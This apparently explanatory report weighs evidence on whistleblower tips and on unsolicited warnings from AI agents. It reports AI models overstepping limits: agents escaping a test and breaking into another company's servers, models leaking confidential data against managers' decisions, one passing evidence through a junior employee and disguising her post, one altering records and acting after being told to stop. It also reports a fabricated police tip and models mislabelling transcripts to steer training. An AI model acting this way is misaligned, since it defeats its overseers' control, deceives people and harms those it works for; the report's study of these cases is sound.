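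The difference between named and anonymous reports has at least two possible explanations. People who hide their names may be less careful or less honest, or investigators may fail to confirm true reports because they often can't question the sender. Anonymous reporters can log back in to answer questions, but at the median organization only 31% did. Reports that arrived outside the hotline and web form, usually in person, had a median confirmation rate of 60%, compared with 39% for the web and 33% for the hotline. This fits the second explanation, since a manager can question someone who reports in person, but nearly all of those people also gave their names, so the first explanation could account for it too.

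### Tips to the US securities regulator

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 whistleblower tips in the year to September 2025. Two people sent roughly 12,000 of them, after sending over 14,000 the year before. With the SEC's other complaints and referrals, the total was a record 53,753. The agency also closed 1,095 investigated matters that year without enforcement action, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

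The SEC pays whistleblowers whose information leads to a successful case with penalties above US$1 million. It paid 48 people in fiscal 2025 and made 65 awards in fiscal 2026 (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). It filed 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2026, but 113 of them followed from earlier convictions or court orders, and many others began without a whistleblower (SEC, 2026).

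Dividing the 48 paid whistleblowers by the year's 27,000 tips gives less than 0.2%, or about 0.3% without the two prolific senders. These percentages don't measure how many tips were true. A case can take years, so most awards are for tips from earlier years. A true tip also earns nothing if the fraud was small, or if SEC staff already knew about it or never used the information. Harry Markopolos's accurate submissions about Madoff would have counted as failures, because the SEC did not act on them. Enforcement actions can also overstate how many tips were true, since many companies settle without admitting anything.

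The figures show how little attention the average tip is likely to get. They also show that the problem of a few senders submitting many tips is not unique to AI. The SEC can at least attribute those 12,000 tips to two people and handle them together.

### Who uncovers large frauds

Another approach is to start with known frauds and find out who exposed them. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits, excluding those that courts dismissed or that settled for small sums, and searched news coverage to find who first revealed each fraud.

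No single group exposed most of the frauds. Excluding cases that a company's own leadership disclosed, employees exposed 17%, the media 13% and industry regulators, such as those for energy or aviation, another 13%. Auditors exposed 10% and the SEC 7%, so the people with an official duty to check the accounts exposed fewer of these frauds than people without one.

The sample excludes cases in which an auditor made a company correct its figures before publication, because shareholders then had nothing to sue over. Auditors may therefore prevent more than a tenth of fraud. The study also doesn't count false accusations, so it can't show how often an employee or journalist who alleges fraud is right. It does show that other people could see many frauds at companies whose auditors had given a clean opinion.

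Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. They compared former clients of the audit firm Arthur Andersen with other companies, because Andersen's collapse in 2002 had brought its former clients under unusually close scrutiny from new auditors and others.

Evidence from smaller frauds supports the same conclusion. In a survey published in 2024, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asked its members about cases they had investigated. Tips had uncovered 43% of the frauds, and external auditors had uncovered 3%. Employees sent about half of the tips, and two groups of outsiders, customers and suppliers, together sent about a third. The members chose which cases to describe, so the cases may not be typical.

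### Internal reports and later lawsuits

Companies whose internal hotlines receive more reports tend to have less legal trouble afterwards, though they might expect the opposite. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found this in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), using NAVEX's records of well over a million reports at American public companies. A report volume one standard deviation higher was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over the next three years.

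Stubben and Welch attribute the link between more reports and fewer lawsuits to managers hearing about problems early and fixing them before anyone sues. The data are consistent with this explanation but can't prove it, because companies weren't randomly assigned to receive more reports. A company whose employees trust it enough to use the hotline may also treat its customers and staff better in other ways. On the other hand, companies with more wrongdoing should receive more reports and face more lawsuits, and this opposite bias makes the finding somewhat more impressive. The finding still doesn't show that an extra report will prevent a lawsuit, and a company that collected reports and ignored them would presumably gain nothing.

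Stubben and Welch also found that managers were nearly 50% more likely to confirm second-hand reports than first-hand ones. This is surprising, since courts usually prefer eyewitnesses. People who report something that happened to them may be too upset to describe it fairly, or may be describing an insult that nobody else heard. A manager shouldn't dismiss a report just because it is second-hand.

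Whistleblowers may also affect the penalties once a regulator acts. Andrew Call and colleagues (2018) compared American enforcement actions over false financial accounts and found larger fines and longer prison sentences in cases involving a whistleblower. The whistleblowers may have supplied better evidence, but they may also have been more willing to report the worst frauds.

### Retaliation

Estimates of the share of whistleblowers who suffer for reporting range from about a fifth to four fifths, depending mainly on whom researchers ask. In the fraud study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 82% of the named employees said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost much of their responsibility. These people had exposed major frauds at large companies, while most whistleblowers report something much less damaging.

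Surveys of ordinary public servants give lower figures. The US Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed federal employees in 1992 and 2010. Both times, about a third of employees who had been identified as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or been threatened with them. A. J. Brown led a study of 118 Australian government agencies in which 22% of whistleblowers said managers or colleagues had treated them badly.

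A less reliable series comes from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit. The share of private and public sector employees who said they suffered retaliation after reporting rose from 22% in 2013 to 79% in 2020. Workplaces are unlikely to have changed that much in seven years, so differences in the surveys probably explain part of the rise.

These figures all rely on whistleblowers' own accounts, and some whistleblowers may wrongly blame their report for their firing. Employers' findings are no more neutral. If a third of people who report wrongdoing suffer retaliation but employers confirm only 16% of retaliation complaints, either many complaints are mistaken or many employers are wrongly clearing themselves.

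Fear of losing income seems to keep people silent. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that when American states raised unemployment benefits, which reduce the income workers lose if they are fired, employees filed more complaints with the federal workplace safety regulator. The states changed their benefits for reasons unrelated to these complaints, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than a survey.

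### Rewards

American law tries to make up for whistleblowers' losses with money. The SEC must pay successful whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects. The False Claims Act, an older law, lets people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep a share. Much of that fraud involves medical bills, so Dyck, Morse and Zingales compared health care with other industries and found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, and the sample contained few health care cases, but a difference that large suggests that rewards encourage employees to report fraud.

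Rewards for whistleblowers may also deter fraud. The 2010 law that created the SEC's programme exposed some companies to these rewards for the first time, while others were already exposed through state laws. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) compared the two groups and estimated that the programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12–22% at the newly exposed companies.

For an employee deciding whether to report, the financial reward is much less certain than the risk. In fiscal 2025 the SEC refused awards to 275 people, more than five times as many as it paid, although some of them had no real connection with the case. One whistleblower identified key witnesses and documents and saved the staff a great deal of time, but received nothing when the award was decided because the SEC had not collected any money from the wrongdoers. The total paid also varies greatly from year to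 year. It fell from US$600 million in 2023 to US$255 million in 2024 and US$60 million in 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*, then recovered to US$158 million in 2026.

### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline. In autumn 2026 the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

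OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It called their conduct a breach of trust but did not describe it in detail. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentions reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

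According to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026), the fired researchers say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. He says talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups says Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

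Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers could have broken a rule about confidential material while doing work they thought the company wanted, and managers could have enforced the rule more strictly because they disliked the researchers' views. The wording of the policy and the messages to METR would be better evidence than either side's description of its motives.

In their letter, the researchers also warn that the firings have made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. That could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings, because employees who can't see the evidence may assume people were fired for disagreeing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers.

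A California law in force since January 2026 protects certain safety staff at developers of the most advanced AI models when they report a serious danger. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with the danger. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so it would probably not protect someone who had told only METR.

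### Whom the law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect people from their employers. The European Union's 2019 directive covers employees, contractors, suppliers, volunteers and others who learn of a breach of certain EU laws through their work. It protects them even if they were mistaken, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. British law protects workers who reasonably believe that they are revealing a danger, a crime or certain other kinds of wrongdoing in the public interest. The United States has many laws for different industries. The law that created the SEC's reward programme requires a whistleblower to be an individual. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that this law protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC.

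An AI system can't claim any of this protection and has no job to lose, but the people who use it or set it up may still need protection. In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) ask whether the EU directive covers someone who delegates reporting to an AI agent or sets up a system that reports automatically. They also point out that the law has not settled who is liable if the machine wrongly discloses something.

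One proposal would count an AI system's disclosure as whistleblowing only if it breaks a duty of secrecy, alleges wrongdoing by the organization that made or deployed the system, and comes from privileged access to information. The disclosure must also fit the reliable evidence and go through an authorised channel, starting with the organization's own compliance staff unless the matter is urgent. The agent that emailed the housing authority would fail this test because it used only public documents and photographs and had no secret to keep. Its message is legally closer to a letter from a passer-by than to a whistleblower's report.

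The legal position of a person who forwards an AI system's finding depends mainly on who that person is. These laws do not protect a tenant who sends the authority a chatbot's analysis of the netting, because she did not learn of the danger through work. She does not risk retaliation from an employer, but she could face a defamation claim if she accused the contractor of fraud.

If an employee of the contractor forwards the same analysis, she has more to lose and a better claim to protection. Using a chatbot shouldn't in itself disqualify her, since protection under these laws depends on what she believed and why. But she may struggle to show reasonable grounds if she only repeated the chatbot's answer. She would have a much stronger case if she had compared the purchase records herself. She may also have broken her duty of confidentiality by giving the chatbot her employer's documents. A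 law that permits her to send them to a regulator does not necessarily permit her to upload them to a software company.

The SEC refuses reward claims that do not come from the claimant's own "independent knowledge or independent analysis". Someone who directed an AI system's review of public accounts and checked its results might meet that condition, but someone who forwarded an unsolicited message from one probably would not.

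### A career at risk and a full set of working

Economists call an action a costly signal if honest people are more willing than dishonest ones to accept the harm it may bring them. Signing an accusation against an employer can be such a signal. Suppose 100 employees each know of a different real danger and another 100 are tempted to invent one. If reporting carries no risk and everyone does it, half the reports are true. If the risk of dismissal deters half of the honest employees and nine tenths of the dishonest ones, the organization receives 50 true reports and 10 false ones, so 83% are true. Retaliation can therefore make the remaining reports more believable but leave the organization less safe, because it never hears about the other 50 dangers.

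A human insider can also answer questions and testify under oath if the matter reaches court. An AI system can't take an oath or be punished for lying, so a person would normally need to introduce and explain its output. In 2025 an American judicial committee proposed holding some machine-generated evidence to the same standard of reliability as expert testimony.

An AI agent risks nothing comparable to a career when it sends a warning, so its willingness to send one is no evidence that the warning is true. The nearest human equivalent is the anonymous report, which investigators confirm about a third of the time. That figure can't be applied to warnings from AI systems, because most anonymous reporters work at the organization and have seen things an outsider has not.

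An AI agent can supply each document it read, the photographs it compared and the calculation it made. Human whistleblowers often can't supply their evidence, because the documents are confidential or because what they know comes from a conversation. If a worker on the scaffold says he saw the foreman swap the labels on the netting, the building safety manager has to decide whether to believe him, and his willingness to risk his job helps her decide. If the agent sends her a photograph and a page from her own purchase records, she can compare the two without having to trust the agent.

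## When the sender is an AI system

In simulations, AI agents sometimes report wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. How often they do it depends heavily on the model and its instructions. In a real case from July 2026, an AI model sent a tip to a police website about a murder it had made up.

### Tests of AI whistleblowing

In May 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed that Claude 4 might contact the authorities if someone told it to take initiative and showed it evidence of serious wrongdoing. The developer Theo Browne then built an informal test, SnitchBench, to see whether other companies' models would do the same. Each model played an internal auditing tool at an invented drug company and read documents showing that managers were hiding deaths in a clinical trial. Each model could write logs and send emails.

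Willison (2025) reports in *How often do LLMs snitch?* that, when told to "act boldly in service of your values", the models contacted the government in 78% of runs and the media in 19%. Claude Opus 4 wrote to the government in every run and to the media in 80%, while OpenAI's o4-mini wrote to the government in about a quarter. Willison thinks the behaviour is mostly due to that one instruction.

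He also ran the scenario himself, giving each model all the documents at once. Claude Opus 4 wrote to the US drug regulator that the company was concealing at least 12 deaths and had counted more than 102 serious adverse events. The o4-mini model wrote only to the company's compliance and legal staff, and reported 7 deaths and 85 events. The documents may contain different totals from different dates, but anyone who received both emails would still have to open the documents to find out which was right.

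Kushal Agrawal and colleagues built a more systematic set of staged scenarios for *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (November 2025). They gave agents an ordinary task and tools, let them come across evidence of misconduct, and recorded whether they reported it without the user's instruction or knowledge. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. Telling the agent to act morally raised the rates substantially. Making the task more complex lowered them, as did providing more tools and a detailed workflow.

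These results suggest that SnitchBench overstates how often an agent busy with other work would report anyone, because its models had little else to do and their instructions encouraged reporting. Agrawal and colleagues also defined whistleblowing broadly. According to Slavkovik and colleagues, that definition includes emailing a company's own compliance team and saving incriminating letters somewhere the user had not approved. The rates Agrawal and colleagues found therefore can't be compared directly with those from tests that count only messages to outsiders.

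A stricter test of newer models found far fewer reports. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in a simulation where an AI assistant works for an AI company that is about to release a new model. According to the release documents, the new model resists a certain kind of attack even when the attacker supplies 150 examples. The assistant finds an older result in which the model failed to resist after 15 examples. Managers review the evidence, tell the assistant they are confident in the published figure and ask it to drop the matter.

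Each model went through the simulation 20 times. Claude Opus 4.7 sent confidential information to outsiders, or tried to, in 3 runs. Six other models did so once each, and the remaining six never did. In total, this happened in 9 of 260 runs, or about 3.5%. Twenty runs are too few to show that a model never leaks, since a model that leaked in 14% of runs on average would still have about a 5% chance of not leaking in any of the 20. The researchers were also looking for bad behaviour and adjusted the scenario against particular models, so the figures are a poor guide to real workplaces or to which model is safest.

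Some models acted indirectly. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 at first accepted the managers' decision. After the employee responsible for the tests resigned and the older results disappeared, it tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It then gave the evidence to a junior researcher called Jenny, warned her that she might lose her job, and told her which outside channels she could use. When she decided to post a question to researchers at other companies, it helped her word the post to look like routine curiosity about methods.

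The people who read Jenny's post would have seen a question from a human colleague. So a warning sent under a person's name may have started with an AI system that chose both the evidence and the messenger. The test did not count Jenny's post as a disclosure by the model, so the 3.5% figure leaves out cases like hers.

The same model can also behave in opposite ways. In another of the simulations, a company founder asks an AI agent to tell investors that they will share $180,000, a figure that hides a $35,000 payment to himself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 altered company records in his favour in 13 of 20 runs. In another run it helped send the misleading notice, then found stronger evidence of fraud and warned investors from the founder's laptop after he told it to stop. So an investor who heard nothing from the agent could not conclude that the accounts were honest.

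### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and said it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page gave no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model asked police to contact it but left the name and contact fields empty.

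Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but did not forbid submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text and not trying to mislead anyone. Anthropic describes this and several other incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and judges that they had "minimal real-world impact".

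The false tip did little direct harm. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. But Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police in October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". According to Bot Mutiny, they also objected that the model had presented an invented account of a murder as a witness's.

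The model had no evidence, so this was not whistleblowing, but it matters to honest senders because the tip looked much like one from a nervous witness. Suppose a tip line receives 100 messages a month from people, and 10 of them are useful. If AI agents add 900 invented messages, the useful share falls from 10% to 1%. A spam filter that removes 95% of the invented messages and 10% of the human ones would leave 135 messages, of which 9 are useful. Detectives would have a manageable number to read again, but would lose one useful tip every month without knowing it.

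A single false tip has a much smaller effect than that. The larger numbers are already a problem for some recipients, such as the volunteers who maintain the data-transfer program curl, who have had to sort through many AI-written security reports. Publicity can also lead people to give one false tip too much weight. A detective who has read about the Philadelphia case may distrust the next message identified as coming from an AI, although an agent that compares public records has little in common with one that makes up sample text.

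Police often keep some details of a crime secret, and a tip that mentions one of them probably comes from someone who knows something. This test won't help an honest AI agent much if it works only from public sources, because it can't know such details. It can instead point to evidence that police can check themselves, such as two published documents with conflicting dates. The Philadelphia tip offered no such evidence, and it referred to a description that did not exist.

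The case also shows that an operator may not know its agent has contacted anyone. Even if the building safety manager traced the email about her netting to the company that ran the agent, the company might first learn of the email from her.

### Should AI systems report on their own judgement?

The essay *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues for letting AI systems used inside AI companies report misconduct. As these systems take over more of the research, employees may no longer see enough detail to notice a theft or a broken safety rule, but an AI agent reading the files might. Telling the user what it has found is not always enough, because the user may be the thief. Unlike an AI agent, a human who reports misconduct also risks their career, as the whistleblower surveys show.

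The same essay gives several arguments against, including that an agent often lacks context any employee would have. In one of its examples, an agent notices that someone has removed three cases from a safety test, which could be sabotage. The records show that two senior engineers approved the change because the tests were unreliable, and that better ones replaced them. An agent that reported the change without checking would accuse innocent people.

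Such mistakes add up because AI systems do so much work, and they can outnumber correct reports because serious misconduct is rare. Suppose agents handle a million tasks a day, 100 of which involve misconduct. If they report 90% of the real cases and one in a thousand of the other tasks, only about 8% of their roughly 1,090 daily reports will be right.

Someone could also plant false evidence so that an agent accuses their rival, and the accusation might look more impartial than if they had made it themselves. In the netting example, a competing contractor could post misleading photographs for an agent to find.

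Users may also stop trusting their own tools. When Anthropic disclosed Claude 4's behaviour in 2025, the entrepreneur Ben Hyak wrote that he would "never give this model access to my computer", according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior*. If many people react this way, agents will have access to less information, including evidence of wrongdoing. Slavkovik and colleagues discuss a smart home that detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's bedroom and calls the police. They favour strong privacy at home and would treat reports about users as exceptions to confidentiality.

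The most general objection is about control. Aengus Lynch, who led the 2026 simulations, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that the assistant's behaviour, even if its motives were ethical, was "clearly an example of AI out of control". An agent that overrides its managers when it is right may also do so when it is wrong, and outsiders can have trouble telling which is happening. AI systems also differ from human whistleblowers, whom supporters could cite as a precedent for overriding managers. A person decides once, about one employer, whereas the same AI model makes such decisions in thousands of organizations and would repeat a mistaken rule in all of them.

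These objections are strongest when the agent reveals something a user entrusted to it. They are much weaker against the agent that wrote to the housing authority, which used only public documents, accused nobody of a crime and asked for a check that a laboratory could do. A false alarm in that case would take up some staff time and cost the authority perhaps HK$20,000.

### What developers' rules say

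The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, prohibits them from pursuing goals of their own. Lynch and colleagues quote a passage that gives "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality" as an example and specifically mentions whistleblowing. A model that discovers its user committing fraud should refuse to help but should not warn the victims itself.

Anthropic's rules have a similar effect but are more tentative. The January 2026 version of Claude's constitution says that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be justified in principle, once other options have run out. But it says Claude should rule out doing so without authorisation for now, because its judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could be serious, and society has not prepared for AI whistleblowers. If Claude sees a reason to depart from what its users want, it should choose the mildest response available,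 such as raising its concern or declining to continue.

Lynch and colleagues still found the constitution ambiguous about the misreported safety test, because it also describes hiding important risks from the public as an illegitimate use of power. Google has published no comparable rules for its Gemini models.

The models don't always follow these rules. *AIs as Whistleblowers* quotes the safety document for Claude Opus 4.7, which calls whistleblowing "unintended behavior" and reports that it occurred only when the model worked inside an organization that was deliberately concealing serious harm. Anthropic advises customers not to give the model powerful tools in such settings.

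Whether the rules would forbid the netting email depends on what the agent's operator asked for. If a tenants' group set up an agent to look for fire hazards and write to landlords, the agent would be doing its task. If someone asked it only to compare repair costs and it wrote to the authority on its own initiative, it would be pursuing an additional goal under OpenAI's rules, however useful the message. The manager can't tell which happened unless the agent explains it in the email. If developers enforce their rules well, recipients will get fewer spontaneous warnings, and a larger share of the warnings they do get will come from agents whose operators wanted them sent.

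### How much weight people give to advice

Psychologists use an experiment to measure how far people follow advice. Participants estimate a quantity, see another person's estimate and can then revise their own. If someone guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and changes the answer to 130, the advice has a weight of 30%. Averaging the two estimates, often a good policy when the adviser is about as well informed as the participant, would give the advice a weight of 50%.

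People usually give advice less weight than that. Phoebe Bailey and colleagues (2022) combined many such experiments and found an average weight of about 39%. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger (2000) suggested that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. The building safety manager is in that position, because she remembers reading the laboratory report but has only an email from the sender.

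Organizations probably discount outside warnings more than participants discounted advice in these experiments. The participants knew advice was part of the task, had no earlier decision to defend and could change their answers without penalty.

### Aversion to algorithms and preference for them

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people trust machines less than they trust other people. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) asked participants to forecast, for example, how well business students would do on their course. Participants could tie their pay to their own forecasts or to those of a statistical model. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform them. The researchers called this "algorithm aversion".

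Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found the opposite. In one experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then received identical advice, which some believed came from an algorithm and others from people. On average, they moved their guesses about 45% of the way toward the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from people. But national security professionals, who made forecasts for a living, relied little on advice from any source, which made them less accurate.

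The two results are compatible because Dietvorst's participants had seen the model fail and Logg's had not. A manager who has never received an AI warning might take the first one seriously, then ignore the second if the first was wrong. She might also treat a false tip from another company's model as an error by "AI" in general, although no experiment described here tested that.

Xin Qin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 163 studies with about 82,000 participants to explain why the results vary. They concluded that people prefer AI when they believe both that it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task does not require attention to an individual's circumstances. If either condition is missing, people tend to prefer a human. Comparing hundreds of purchase records with photographs seems to meet both conditions. Deciding whether a particular building is safe for the people inside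 probably does not, since managers tend to think of their own buildings as special cases. If so, the same agent might be more persuasive if it reported a mismatch between two documents than if it said the building was dangerous.

### The trust lost by disclosing AI use

A tenant who used a chatbot to analyse the photographs has to decide whether to mention it. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments and found that people trusted someone less when that person disclosed using AI for their work. Students' trust in a professor who used AI for grading fell by about 16%, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by about 20%. Trust also fell, though less, among people with favourable views of technology. Schilke and Reimann argue that this happens because people see AI-assisted work as less legitimate, meaning less in keeping with how the job ought to be done.

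Admitting to using AI appears to reduce trust, but in the same research, trust fell further when a third party exposed it. A tenant who doesn't mention that she used AI therefore risks losing more trust than if she had admitted it, and the risk is greater if her email reads like a chatbot's.

Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll (2025) found a similar penalty in four experiments with more than 4,400 participants. The participants expected or judged people who used AI at work to be lazier and less competent than people who used other kinds of help.

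These experiments measure opinions of the sender, which may matter less when the recipient can judge the message itself. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. Most people believed the label, but it did not significantly affect how much the argument changed their minds. Trust in the sender should matter more for a claim about netting, which depends partly on whether the photographs are genuine, than for a policy argument, which readers can judge from the text alone. Still, the result suggests that a message containing its own evidence can persuade people even when it is labeled as AI-written.

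Some of the lost trust may be reasonable. If people who rely on chatbots check their claims less carefully on average, learning that a tenant used one is a reason to trust her warning less, though the photograph is better evidence of whether she is right.

### AI advice against an expert's judgement

Several experiments, mostly in medicine, compare AI advice with a human expert's. Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde (2024) gave 2,280 people identical answers to medical questions. People who thought AI had been involved rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow them, even when they believed a doctor had worked with the AI.

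Susanne Gaube and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test in which 265 doctors examined chest X-rays and received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it carried the AI label, but wrong advice made doctors' diagnoses less accurate whichever label it had. Doctors' opinion of an adviser can therefore be a poor guide to how much the advice affects them.

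In both experiments, each participant received advice under one label at a time, so neither had people choose between an AI system's warning and an official's earlier assurance of safety. No published experiment appears to have tested an unsolicited AI warning against a certificate. Researchers could study this by sending managers the same warning under a person's name or an AI agent's, with or without a valid certificate on file, and counting how many order a test. Until then, claims about how much an AI label reduces the response to a safety warning are extrapolations from studies of grading, advertising and medical advice.

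The medical results suggest that the AI agent starts at a disadvantage. The manager would probably trust its message less because a machine wrote it, and an accredited laboratory's assessment contradicts it. If she asked an AI system for a second opinion on the netting, she would have chosen the adviser and the question herself, so studies of AI use at work may overstate how receptive people would be to an unsolicited message from a stranger.

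### Why ten agents are not ten witnesses

If ten tenants independently say the netting looks wrong, the manager should be far more worried than if one does. Ten AI agents built on the same model add much less evidence beyond the first report. They learned from the same data, so if one mistakes the shadow of a scaffold pole for a different weave, the others probably will too. Giving the agents different photographs does not fully solve this, because the same kind of shadow may appear in every photograph.

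The earlier netting figures show how much this matters. With a valid certificate on file, one careful sender's warning raises the risk to about 20%. The effect of a second warning depends on how closely the second agent's answers follow the first's:

| Second agent | Likelihood ratio of its warning | Risk after both warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Makes its errors independently | 12 | 76% |
| Repeats three quarters of the first agent's correct warnings and half of its false alarms | 1.5 | 28% |
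| Always repeats the first agent | 1 | 20% |

In the last case, eight more copies would still leave the risk at 20%. The manager does learn something when separate runs of one model agree. The model can give different answers to the same question, so agreement makes a random error less likely, but it can't rule out an error that the model makes every time.

Using models from different companies helps only to a limited extent, because they often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) examined the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, models that choose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models also tended to share errors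 across companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved.

The 60% figure comes from exam questions and may not hold for photographs of scaffolding, so it can't be used directly in the netting calculation. It is still evidence against treating warnings from three companies' models as three independent opinions. Better models make fewer mistakes, so each warning is more valuable, but a second model is less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

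People are not good at allowing for overlap between sources. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann (2019) found that many participants treated overlapping reports as separate evidence. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists who used an AI tool gave its predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement and failed to allow for the overlap between the two. A manager could similarly give too little weight to one AI warning and too much to ten overlapping ones.

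The ten messages may also come from one person, since an operator can start ten agents with different names and writing styles in minutes. A tenant organising ten neighbours would have to persuade each of them. The manager can therefore learn little from the number of messages unless she knows who runs the agents and which model they use.

The same problem arises if the authority uses AI to screen the messages it receives. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. A screening system built on the sender's model may accept a false alarm because it misreads the photograph in the same way. Its approval would then add almost no evidence to the original warning.

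Shared values can distort the screening too. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the models were told that this label would help train future models not to refuse. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time. When the researchers reversed only the stated consequence, its error rate fell to 3%. Under the original wording, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was wrong in 11% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1%.

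The researchers chose transcripts about issues that Claude models seem to care about, so the comparison between companies may be unfair to Claude. Stricter definitions also cut the Claude models' error rates to about 7% to 23%, or less, partly because some of the models declined to answer. But the change in Opus 4.8's answers is hard to explain as a misunderstanding, since the transcripts stayed the same. A screening model might not judge the evidence on its merits if it has information that a warning will stop work on a building or embarrass the company that made the model.

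New evidence would help the manager more than asking another model. A photograph taken on a different day and from a different angle could show that the odd weave was a shadow, and a sample from the scaffold could be examined without relying on any model to interpret an image.

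## AI-written security reports: how one group of recipients responded

Software projects have counted how often outsiders' reports of security flaws are correct, which nobody has done for AI agents' warnings about scaffold netting. People regularly report flaws in programs that others have already reviewed, tested and audited. The programmers who maintain the software, called maintainers, investigate each report and decide whether it is correct. Since 2024, a growing share of these reports has come from people who used AI to find the flaw, write the report or both.

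The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has thirty billion installations. Outside experts have audited the code five times. A software audit doesn't certify that the code has no flaws beyond those it lists, but it gives the maintainers some reason to doubt a stranger who calls the code dangerous. Under curl's disclosure policy, the project publishes every security report, valid or not, once the team has dealt with it. The false warnings are on record along with the true ones, which is rare in disaster inquiries.

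### From private report to public fix

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could exploit. Announcing one before a fix exists helps attackers, so projects usually ask reporters to keep it secret until the fix is ready. This arrangement is called coordinated disclosure. At curl, according to its policy and to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, it works like this:

1. The reporter submits a private report through HackerOne, a website that handles such reports for many organizations.
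2. The security team, which had seven members in 2025, assesses the claim, asks questions and runs any code that is supposed to trigger the flaw.
3. If the flaw is real, the team rates it low, medium, high or critical and works out a fix with the reporter.
4. The team writes a public notice and gives the flaw a CVE number, an identifier that security staff everywhere use.
5. Up to seven days before the release, the team privately warns the groups that package curl for operating systems.
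6. The project releases the fix and publishes the notice together.

Deadlines stop a slow maintainer from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely. *Security bugs*, the reporting rules for the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, lets developers hold back a finished fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases. Some researchers set their own deadlines. Google's Project Zero team normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details.

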